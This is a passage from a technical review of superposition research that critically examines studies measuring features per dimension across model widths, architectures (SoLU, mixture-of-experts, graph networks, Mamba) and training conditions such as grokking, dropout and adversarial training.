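Depth could even reverse the effect of width. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) compares two hypothetical models with equal numbers of parameters, one with width *m* and *L* layers and the other with width 2*m* and *L*/4 layers. Kaplan et al. (2020) found that performance depends only weakly on this choice of shape, so Katta assumes that both models reach the same loss and learn the same *F* features. Katta also assumes that each layer has as many neurons as its width, which gives the first model *mL* neurons and the second *mL*/2. The wider model must therefore represent twice as many features per neuron.

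Katta thinks this result contradicts the usual theory of superposition, because packing more features per neuron requires sparser features, and sparsity depends on the data, which is the same for both models. But the result contradicts the theory only if both models already pack in as many features as sparsity allows. The formula Katta uses gives the minimum number of neurons needed for a set of features, and the narrower model may have many more than that. The wider model could then pack its features more tightly without any change in the data.

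The argument also assigns each feature to a single layer, although the residual stream can carry a feature through many layers. Counting by total neurons may therefore exaggerate the difference. The argument is still a useful warning for comparisons within model families, because widening a model by making it shallower could have the opposite effect on features per neuron from widening it while making it deeper.

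### Capacity estimates from token embeddings

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated how many nearly perpendicular directions would fit in dozens of language models. Guha computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens in the token embedding and took the average plus two standard deviations as ε, the overlap that the model tolerates between unrelated directions. Guha also optimized sets of up to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions to find how small their largest overlap could be. In the simplest version of the fitted formula, the number of directions that fit in *m* dimensions is

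$$k \le m\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{1.293}\right)$$

Guha reports that among models whose embeddings are nearly perpendicular, wider ones tend to have smaller ε. The interpretation is that large models use their extra width to reduce overlap rather than to fit more features. However, ε would also fall with width if the directions were random, because cosine similarities between random directions at width *m* have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*m*, which gives an ε of 2/√*m*. The table compares Guha's values with this baseline in three model families. Models within a family share a tokenizer.

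| Model | Width | ε | ε for random directions | Ratio | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 | 40 million |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 2.4 | 511 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 | 6 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 | 122 billion |
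| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 2.2 | 120 million |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 1.9 | 15 million |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5,120 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 2.0 | 29 million |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 2.8 | 8.5 billion |

ε does not fall steadily with size in any of the three families, and in Llama 2 it rises. The largest model in each family is the furthest from random directions. The overall trend Guha reports may therefore come partly from the geometry of wide spaces and partly from differences between families.

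The capacity figures are even harder to interpret, because a model whose token embeddings overlap more gets a higher capacity, whether the overlap reflects a tolerance for interference or just many related words. This is why the estimate for Llama 2 70B is 200 million times the estimate for Llama 2 7B, though the model is only twice as wide. For Llama 2 7B, the simple formula gives 2.2 billion directions. The version with four fitted constants, which Guha used for the table, gives 40 million. Both are far more than the 32,000 vectors used for the fit. Guha cautions that capacity is a geometric upper limit and that a model may use much less of it, and recommends it only for relative comparisons.

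Small models also often use the same matrix for the token embedding and the output head, while larger models in the same family use separate ones. Nearly all of the models with overlap ε above 0.2 share the matrix. In Qwen 2.5, ε is 0.36, 0.26 and 0.21 at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then falls to 0.075 at 7 billion. A sudden drop like this may have little to do with width.

These values also conflict with the 1/*m* curve. If the average plus two standard deviations is 0.36, the average squared similarity must be at least 0.36²/5, or 0.026. That is 23 times 1/*m* for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, which is 896 dimensions wide. If the model uses the same matrix as its output head, its squared overlap must be far above the curve that Liu and colleagues describe, though their noisy data may include such exceptions. When a model family changes design between sizes, the comparison with 1/*m*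 should exclude models that use one matrix for both embedding and output, or treat them separately.

### Counting concepts in two protein models

Overlaps between tokens do not show how many features the layers in between represent. To measure that, researchers need to apply the same dictionary method to several sizes of one model family. Bereska and colleagues computed ψ for only one size of Pythia, but ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, offers a partial comparison. Its tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so every size receives the same tokens.

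*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) trained TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations by itself. All the dictionaries had 20,480 latents, with 100 active. The researchers compared each latent with 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label parts of proteins. They counted a concept as found if some latent detected it with an F1 above 0.5.

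| Model and SAE | Concepts found | Latent–concept pairs | Pairs per concept | Concepts per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million, Matryoshka | 72 | 287 | 4.0 | 0.23 |
| 8 million, TopK | 95 | 844 | 8.9 | 0.30 |
| 3 billion, Matryoshka | 233 | 2,677 | 11.5 | 0.09 |
| 3 billion, TopK | 233 | 2,461 | 10.6 | 0.09 |

The larger model had 2.5 to 3.2 times as many detectable concepts as the smaller one, but it is eight times as wide (2,560 dimensions against 320), so it had about a third as many concepts per dimension. This can happen when a wider model learns more features, but not enough to fill the added dimensions.

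These numbers do not establish that the larger model has less superposition. No model can score more than the 476 concepts on the list, and the larger model may have many features that nobody has labeled. The smaller model may never have learned the concepts it is missing. It probably knows less about proteins, since it predicts much less accurately which amino acids touch in the folded protein. The number of pairs per concept suggests that both dictionaries give several latents to the same labeled property, so counting latents would not fix the comparison.

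An earlier study of the same small model shows how much the count depends on the method. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) found up to 143 concepts in a single layer, while Parsan and colleagues found 72 and 95. Simon and Zou used dictionaries of 10,240 latents with a penalty on total activation, and trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings. The two studies' counts differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2, not much less than the difference Parsan and colleagues found between models.

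Simon and Zou also tested individual neurons and found up to 46 per layer that matched a concept, covering 15 concepts. They take the gap between 15 and 143 to suggest that the model represents most concepts in superposition. But the gap could arise without superposition, because 143 concepts could all have orthogonal directions in 320 dimensions, and the "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, which need not line up with features.

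Parsan and colleagues also used different dictionary sizes relative to model width, with 64 latents per dimension for the small model and 8 for the large one. The large model would need 163,840 latents to match the small model's ratio. Since dictionary size and the number of active latents both change what an SAE finds, a fair comparison would repeat the count at several values of each. It would also include at least one model of intermediate size, because two sizes are not enough to tell whether concepts per dimension fall steadily with width or rise before they fall, as features per dimension do in the toy model of Guo and colleagues.

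## Superposition in different architectures

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that superposition is not inevitable because it depends on what an architecture permits, so designers could limit it. Two sizes of one model family share most of their design, but two architectures may differ in almost every part. The clearest way to test the review's claim is therefore to change one component of a network and keep the rest the same.

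### Softmax linear units

In 2022 most transformers applied a function called GeLU in their MLP layers. It roughly multiplies each neuron's input *x* by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on *x*. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) instead multiplies it by a share that depends on every neuron in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The neurons in a SoLU layer suppress one another, and features spread over many neurons shrink the most. For example, a feature's activation might have length 2 in a layer of four neurons. If the feature lies along one neuron, SoLU turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71 percent of the length. If the feature is spread evenly, SoLU turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which keeps 25 percent.

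In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of transformers with 1 to 64 layers that had the same settings apart from the activation function. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like a standard one 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers then added layer normalization after SoLU, subtracting the mean of each token's activations and dividing by their standard deviation. With this addition, each SoLU model performed like a standard model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The final comparison therefore changed both the activation function and the normalization.

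The researchers sampled 60 neurons from each of the two kinds of model at each of five sizes, and another 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU. Some of them rated all 660 without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages to which it responded strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest responses.

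In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of standard neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, which have about 50 billion parameters, 33 percent of standard neurons and 42 percent of SoLU neurons passed. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of each difference is about 9 percentage points. The 9-point gap in the largest models could therefore be chance, but a 25-point gap that recurs at four sizes is unlikely to be. The model with only the extra normalization scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU accounts for only part of the gain.

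The ratings compare model sizes, not layers, but Elhage and colleagues observed informally that SoLU helped most in early layers, where they had previously understood almost no neurons. With SoLU, they found many neurons there that respond to words split over several tokens, or to a word in one language, such as "die" in German.

*Softmax Linear Units* also reports signs that SoLU hid some features rather than removing them. The raters saw activations before normalization, but the rest of the network receives them after it. For example, if the inputs to four neurons are (4, 0, 0, 0) on one token and (1, 1, 0, 0) on another, the first neuron's activations after SoLU are 3.79 and 0.37. After normalization they are 1.73 and 1.00. A rater who looks only at the strongest activations before normalization would miss the second token, although the network uses the neuron's activation there.

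To check for this, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" as descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, far more examples failed to fit that description after normalization than before. The test covered a single neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. A second piece of evidence is that SoLU's performance loss disappeared once weak, spread-out activations could have a large effect again. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence for superposition. But normalization can also make training easier, which was their original reason for adding it.

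In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations may well have others at weaker ones, and that the ratings are probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. The ratings also had no control with random directions. SoLU made neurons easier to describe, but the experiment did not measure whether the layers represented fewer features per dimension.

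### Toy mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces an MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the *k* highest-scoring ones run. A dense model uses every neuron for every token.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted the networks from *Toy Models of Superposition* to this design. Each expert compresses the input features into *m* dimensions and reconstructs them. They measure features per dimension as

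$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where *p*ₑ describes how much the router uses expert *e*, and ‖*W*ᵉ‖²_F is the sum of the squared lengths of the expert's feature directions. As in the earlier toy models, these lengths are mostly close to 0 or 1, so the sum is roughly the number of features in the expert.

Only active experts should count, because an expert that the router skips produces no activations and so cannot interfere with anything. Suppose each of four experts has five dimensions and represents five different features at right angles. The model represents 20 features, but only five dimensions are active on each token, so dividing one by the other would give four features per dimension even though no two features overlap. The formula averages over the experts in use and gives 1.

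The main comparison has 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in every model:

| Model | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts (*k*) | Active dimensions per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| MoE | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| MoE | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| MoE | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell with each increase in the number of experts. In a smaller example with 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions represented 10 of them (1.7 per dimension), while three experts with two dimensions each represented 8 in total (1.3 per dimension).

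Part of the fall with more experts could come from the formula. The paper describes *p*ₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight in the output. With *k* active experts, the probabilities add up to *k*, but the weights add up to 1. If the paper used the weights, dividing by *k* makes the result too low by a factor of *k*, which is 2 for the ten-expert model and 5 for the twenty-expert model. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model is unaffected because *k* = 1.

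Less superposition also went with worse reconstruction. The dense model had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. We would expect this if the dense model gained by representing more features. Chaudhari and colleagues show that an MoE could in principle avoid superposition without worsening reconstruction, by having one expert for every possible combination of active features. With 100 features and five active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts.

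Routing does not guarantee that an expert represents any feature without superposition. In 100 trained models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no such feature. Chaudhari and colleagues call features without superposition monosemantic, meaning that their directions do not overlap, not that each has its own neuron. They are uncertain whether the results carry over to real language models.

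### Probing trained mixture-of-experts models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues to compare 12 trained MoE and dense language models on 58 concepts from parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the MoE models, then kept the best score. They matched models by active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses on each token.

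The best expert often reached a nearly perfect F1 with a single neuron, and the gap between the MoE and dense models was largest in that case. Models with sparser routing scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 percent of its experts per token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 25 percent. To rule out total size as the cause, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters, and the MoE model scored higher.

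However, Herbst and colleagues tested the two kinds of model differently. They probed each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router had already acted as a coarse filter. Suppose an expert receives 90 percent of a concept's 2,500 examples and 10 percent of the 2,500 others. A probe that always predicts the concept then has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95, without using any neuron. On a dense layer, the same probe has an F1 of 0.67. Unless the researchers rebalanced the filtered tokens, part of the MoE advantage comes from the router's filtering.

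Taking the best expert also favors models with many experts, because the result is the highest of more scores. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert in Mixtral would receive 1,250 of the 5,000 tokens and each expert in Qwen3 about 300, with only 75 of those in the test set. Scores from small test sets vary more, so the best of many will be higher by chance. Both effects grow as routing gets sparser, the same trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to less polysemantic neurons. A fairer test would use the same filtered tokens for the dense model's probes and take the best score from an equal number of randomly chosen groups of neurons.

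Even with those controls, a high score would not be enough to show that a model has fewer features per dimension. Herbst and colleagues found experts that specialize in tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. A neuron in such an expert may look monosemantic because the expert never receives the text that would reveal the neuron's other meanings. The score is still useful for interpreting the model, since those meanings have no effect as long as the router sends that text to other experts.

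### Mostly zero weights

Some designs reduce the connections between neurons rather than the number of active neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

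They then measured how much of a model it takes to do a simple task. For each of 20 tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quote to close a string, they removed as many neurons and other units as possible while keeping the task loss at a set level, replacing each removed unit with its average activation. They call what remains a circuit and measured its size by counting the nonzero weights between the remaining units. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense ones.

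This is evidence that the computations are easier to trace, but circuit size does not measure how many features each neuron represents. If ten neurons each read from the same ten entries of the residual stream, the circuit has 100 connections. If each neuron reads a single entry, it has ten. Every neuron could represent exactly one feature in both circuits. The sparse models also have far more dimensions for a given number of nonzero weights, so they could represent the same features with less overlap just because they are wider. Gao and colleagues found that some units in their circuits were monosemantic over the whole training distribution, and others were not. They have not scaled the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

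In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrinks each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer to a single neuron with no nonlinear function. A gating network picks eight neurons from a very large pool, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. At four matched training-compute budgets, transformers with this layer predicted text about as well as the best alternatives, or better. Adding a nonlinear function worsened perplexity, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 at the largest budget.

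In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, the selected groups of neurons formed clusters, with character names close to pronouns. Schug did not count features. Superposition could also have moved into the gating network, which reduces each token's activation to 128 numbers before scoring the neurons. For a pool of a million neurons, it computes 2,000 scores from those numbers. All the features that determine which neurons to select have to pass through these 128 dimensions, so measuring only the neurons could miss the part of the layer with the most superposition.

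### Small convolutional networks

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) used SoLU to test for superposition in image classifiers. They compared three kinds of bottleneck, a block that widens or narrows the list of channels to save parameters. They put each kind in the same network, with the same depth and training settings. They then added SoLU and layer normalization at the end of every block and measured how much accuracy fell on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They argue that a large drop means the network relied on interference.

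| Bottleneck | Accuracy lost with batch normalization | Accuracy lost with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted (MobileNetV2 and V3) | Nearly 50% | 17% |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt-like | 6% | 1% |

Batch normalization rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch of images, while layer normalization uses only the current image. The type of bottleneck matters within each column, and Hollard and colleagues conclude that it matters most. But switching only the normalization reduces the loss by more than 30 points in the first two rows, which could reflect how well SoLU trains with batch normalization. Their version of SoLU includes the extra layer normalization that, according to Elhage and colleagues, lets spread-out features through. So the test does not prevent superposition, and a fall in accuracy is only weak evidence of it.

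Their second measure gave different results from the first. They computed the overlap between the activation patterns of pairs of channels, from 0 for perpendicular patterns to 1 for identical ones. Overlaps were mostly low in both MobileNetV3, which lost about half its accuracy, and ConvNeXt, which lost almost none. This measure compares channels rather than features. Two channels with identical patterns are redundant, which is almost the opposite of one channel representing several features.

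### Graph networks

*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) compares three architectures on the same tasks at the same widths, with features that the researchers knew in advance. Graph networks process nodes and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer updates a node by combining its neighbors' activations, and a pooling step then merges all the nodes into one list of numbers for the whole graph. GCN takes a kind of average of the neighbors' activations, GIN adds them up and applies a small MLP, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbor.

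They estimated a direction for each feature from trained probes or class averages and stacked the directions into a matrix. From the entropy of the matrix's singular values, they computed an effective rank, the number of dimensions the directions use, in the same way that *F* counts latents. Their superposition index is the number of features divided by this rank. Four features at right angles have an index of 1. If two of the four directions coincide, the effective rank is about 2.96 and the index is 1.35. Unused dimensions in the layer don't affect the index.

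Their other measure compares the average squared overlap with the two reference values used for output heads:

$$\text{normalized overlap} = \frac{\text{measured} - \text{minimum}}{\text{random} - \text{minimum}}$$

A value of 0 means the best possible arrangement and 1 means no better than random. This corrects for width, but only works well if features don't greatly outnumber dimensions. For the earlier example of 50,000 token directions in 512 dimensions, a 1 percent measurement error would shift the result by about 1.

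For one task, Pertl and colleagues trained each architecture 250 times, with identical settings and 16 dimensions per layer, to detect rings of three, four, five and six nodes. In 88 percent of GCN runs, 64 percent of GAT runs and 44 percent of GIN runs, at least one pair of ring features had nearly parallel directions in the nodes' activations (absolute cosine similarity above 0.9). The researchers attribute this order to how much each architecture blends signals from neighboring nodes.

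Four features fit easily into 16 dimensions, so a lack of room cannot explain the overlap. A feature counted as present if its probe scored at least 0.6, which is a low bar when chance is 0.5. Two weak probes may both detect that a node is in some ring, in which case the index counts one feature as two. In a different task, GCN trained with ten times the learning rate of the other two architectures and for twice as many epochs, so differences in those results may come partly from training.

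### Mamba's "effective dimensionality"

State-space models differ from transformers in almost every part except the residual stream. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with every new token, instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies Mamba, the best-known model of this type, at 130 million parameters. Several of the paper's analyses compare it with GPT-2 small, which has 124 million.

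Mohan and colleagues give three numbers for superposition, all for Mamba alone: an interference score of 0.58, an activation sparsity of 0.015 and an "effective dimensionality" of 0.189. They note that 0.189 is much lower than the hidden size of 768 and conclude that the model reuses a few dimensions for a larger number of features. But 0.189 cannot be a count of dimensions, because activations that vary at all occupy at least one. It may be a fraction, in which case Mamba would use about 145 of its 768 dimensions. Even that would not be evidence of superposition, because a layer with 145 equally strong features at right angles would have the same value, and Mohan and colleagues did not count features.

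The interference score of 0.58, which they call mild, has a similar problem. If the score is an average cosine similarity between feature directions, 0.58 would be extreme, because random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03 in absolute value.

Their autoencoder could not have revealed superposition either. It compresses the 768 entries to 230 before they train a dictionary of 512 elements on the result. That is 0.67 elements per dimension of the original activations, so a ψ computed from this dictionary could not exceed 0.67.

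Mohan and colleagues applied the same measure to Mamba and GPT-2, computing how unequally the variance of the activations is spread over individual coordinates. By this measure, sparsity fell from about 60 percent in Mamba's early layers to 15 percent in its late ones, and from 55 to 15 percent in GPT-2. The profiles are similar, but this sparsity value changes if we rotate the activations, so it does not measure how many features share the space.

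### A fair comparison of a transformer and a state-space model

The Pythia models are a better comparison for Mamba than GPT-2, which was trained on different text and uses a different tokenizer. Pythia and the original Mamba models were both trained on the Pile and share a tokenizer, so they receive the same tokens at the same positions, and neither has the advantage of having trained on more similar text.

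| | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the residual stream | 768 | 768 |
| Layer outputs added to the stream | 24 (12 attention, 12 MLP) | 24 |
| Nonlinear units per layer | 3,072 neurons | 1,536 channels |
| Memory of earlier tokens, per layer | Grows with the text | 24,576 numbers |

The residual stream is the only one of these sites where both models have the same *N* and the activations play the same role. If we instead measured the nonlinear units and found 6,000 effective features in each model, ψ would be 2.0 for Pythia and 3.9 for Mamba only because *N* differs. The memories are even harder to compare because Pythia's has no fixed size. Measuring the stream after each Pythia layer and after every second Mamba layer would compare points where both models have added the same number of outputs to it.

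Bereska and colleagues describe their entropy measure ψ as independent of SAE type, so it can be used for both models. The SAEs should have the same dictionary size, number of active latents and training tokens, and the comparison should be repeated with several dictionary sizes, numbers of active latents and seeds. Each model also needs its own check for outliers. Because the tokens match, one crosscoder trained on both models could serve as a second method.

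Each model needs its own random-weight control, because the architecture affects what an SAE finds even without training. Suppose ψ is 6 for Pythia and 4 for Mamba, but 5 and 2 for their random copies. Pythia has the higher ψ, but training raised it by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 2 in Mamba.

A random-weight control for Mamba should draw the sizes of the state's rates at random but keep the rates negative. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by e^(*a*Δ) at each token, where Δ is a positive step size and *a* is the negative rate, so the number fades. If the random weights made *a* positive, the state would grow with every token and the activations would soon be far larger than in the trained model.

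Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M still differ in parameter count and in how well they predict text, so comparing only this pair cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effects of those differences. Both families also include models with widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 2,560, and each of these widths has a pair in which the Mamba model has twice as many layers as the Pythia model. Measuring all four pairs would show whether a difference in ψ persists as the models grow.

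## Superposition during training

Two networks with the same architecture and width can still differ in superposition, because training determines which features a layer represents. Bereska and colleagues tracked *F*, the number of effective features, through one training run. They also measured how *F* responds to dropout and adversarial training. These experiments all used small networks. For language models, researchers have instead trained dictionaries on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

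### Grokking

Grokking is sudden generalization long after a network has memorized its training data. Bereska and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 53, so that 30 + 40 gives 17. The network had one hidden layer of 48 neurons and learned from 40 percent of the 2,809 possible pairs. They trained it for 25,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 250.

*F* fell sharply when the network began to answer the held-out pairs correctly. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network first stores each training answer separately, using many features in superposition, and then replaces these stored answers with a compact rule for addition. They compared *F* with the local learning coefficient, which estimates a network's complexity from how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The coefficient rose early in training and then fell smoothly, and its correlation with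 *F* was 0.908.

That correlation adds little evidence, because any two quantities that fall during training will correlate. For example, a straight decline has a correlation of 0.85 with a single step down 60 percent of the way through. The timing of the drop is better evidence, but it comes from one random seed. The link would be much more convincing if other seeds generalized at different times and *F* dropped when each one generalized.

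Part of the drop could also come from smaller activations, because the network was trained with weight decay, which can shrink them. Repeating the measurement with a fixed number of active latents would test this.

### Dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's neurons to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any single neuron. Bereska and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marshall and Kirchner, who found that dropout makes networks spread each feature over several neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic. Even so, measured superposition fell when Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the parity task described earlier. *F* decreased steadily, by up to half, as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9.

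Dropout can increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition. Without dropout, a layer of four neurons could represent four features with one neuron each. Every neuron would be monosemantic and ψ would be 1, but losing a neuron would erase a feature. With dropout, the layer might represent only two features, with directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). Losing one neuron would then leave three quarters of each feature's reading, plus some interference from the other feature. All four neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles and ψ is 0.5. Spreading each feature across more neurons makes it more reliable but leaves less room for other features.

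Wider networks were less sensitive to dropout, as we would expect if they had more neurons than they needed. However, accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose. At a rate of 0.9, a layer of 16 neurons has only 1.6 active neurons on average, so the narrow networks may have had fewer features because they learned less of the task. Comparing *F* only between networks with the same accuracy would separate the two explanations.

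### Weight decay

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to move toy models between weak and strong superposition. In models with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, they lowered the decay setting from 1 to −1, where negative values pull feature vectors toward length 1. The number of represented features rose smoothly as the setting fell, across a range of feature frequencies. Among models of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss.

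A simplified calculation shows why decay removes rare features first. Suppose a feature is active with probability *p*, its direction has length *s*, and no other feature interferes with it. The model reconstructs the feature at *s*² times its true strength. With the strengths that Liu and colleagues use, the loss is (4/3)*p*(1 − *s*²)². Under plain gradient descent with decay γ, *s* changes at the rate

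$$s\left[\frac{16}{3}\,p\,(1-s^2) - \gamma\right]$$

A short direction grows only if *p* is above 3γ/16. With γ = 0.1, the model would lose every feature active on less than 1.9 percent of inputs. Liu and colleagues used an optimizer that rescales the gradients, so their threshold will differ, but their models also kept mainly the common features.

Developers usually train language models with ordinary weight decay, yet the models still represent every token in the output head. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language-model loss favors a nonzero direction even for rare tokens, because the model must lower their scores when they are unlikely. They also point out that these models are wide enough to give tokens nearly perpendicular directions. They expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models, but they did not test this by training language models with different amounts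 of decay. A test would need to correct for activation scale, which weight decay also changes.

Superposition can change the order in which a model learns features. In the toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a model without superposition learns features one after another, from most to least important. When a random matrix compresses the features into fewer dimensions, the model learns many of them in parallel, and its loss falls faster in the middle of training. The number of learned features could therefore rise gradually in one model and almost all at once in another, even with the same training data.

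### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to these inputs, because an attacker can exploit the interference between overlapping features. If so, adversarial training, in which a network learns from such examples, should reduce superposition.

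Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks with one hidden layer had 8 to 512 neurons, the convolutional ones had 8 to 64 filters, and ResNet-18 had a quarter to twice its standard width. They varied task difficulty by using 2, 3, 5 or 10 image classes. The attack strength ε, the most an attacker can change any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 to 0.3. They trained an SAE on each layer, with 4 latents per dimension and λ = 0.1, and measured *F* on both clean and altered images.

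Adversarial training changed *F* in both directions:

| Network and task | Change in *F* compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as high |
| Three classes | Higher with weak attacks, lower with strong ones |
| Ten classes | Up to 60 percent lower, mostly in early layers |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50 percent lower |
| ResNet-18, middle layers | Little change |
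| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as high |

Width also affected whether networks gained or lost features. Among networks with one hidden layer, the narrowest lost features no matter how few classes there were, while the widest gained features even with ten classes. At a quarter of the standard width, ResNet-18's late layers no longer gained features, and its early layers lost fewer than at the standard width.

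Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is for the network's size. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity keeps fewer features, possibly with less overlap. For ResNet-18, they suggest that early layers drop vulnerable features because small changes to pixels easily disrupt the simple patterns they detect, while late layers can safely add features because they represent more abstract properties. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not identify which features the networks added or dropped.

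The results count against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. If adversarial training gives some networks more features, then having fewer features cannot fully explain why adversarially trained networks often seem easier to interpret.

The dictionary size caps ψ at 4, so a ResNet-18 layer whose *F* rose fourfold must have started with ψ at or below 1, which Bereska and colleagues count as no superposition. The layer may have been filling unused dimensions. Adversarial training could also have altered the scale of the activations, which would change the effect of the fixed λ.

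The summary statistics for ResNet-18 are hard to reconcile with the stated attack strengths. Bereska and colleagues fit a straight line to *F* against ε and divide its slope by the value of *F* without attacks. For the widest ResNet-18, this normalized slope is close to 80, which would mean *F* increases 25-fold as ε rises by 0.3. That is far more than the largest gain in any layer. Their CIFAR-10 attacks take ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by only about 0.08. The ResNet-18 runs probably used much weaker attacks, so we can't compare their slopes with those of the other networks. A straight line is also a poor fit when *F* rises and then falls, as it did with three classes.

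Bereska and colleagues list several results they cannot explain, including this rise and fall. The gap between *F* on clean and altered images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, contrary to the overall trend. Fully connected networks lost the most features in the first layer, while convolutional networks lost the most in the second. The results were also statistically clearer for convolutional networks.

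### Which features language models learn first

Several groups have tracked features through language model training. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint have their latents in a different order and learn partly different ones, so a new latent may not mean a new feature. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE, so a latent tends to keep its number. They applied this to Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Other groups fit one crosscoder to many checkpoints, so each latent has one activation shared across checkpoints and a separate direction at each.

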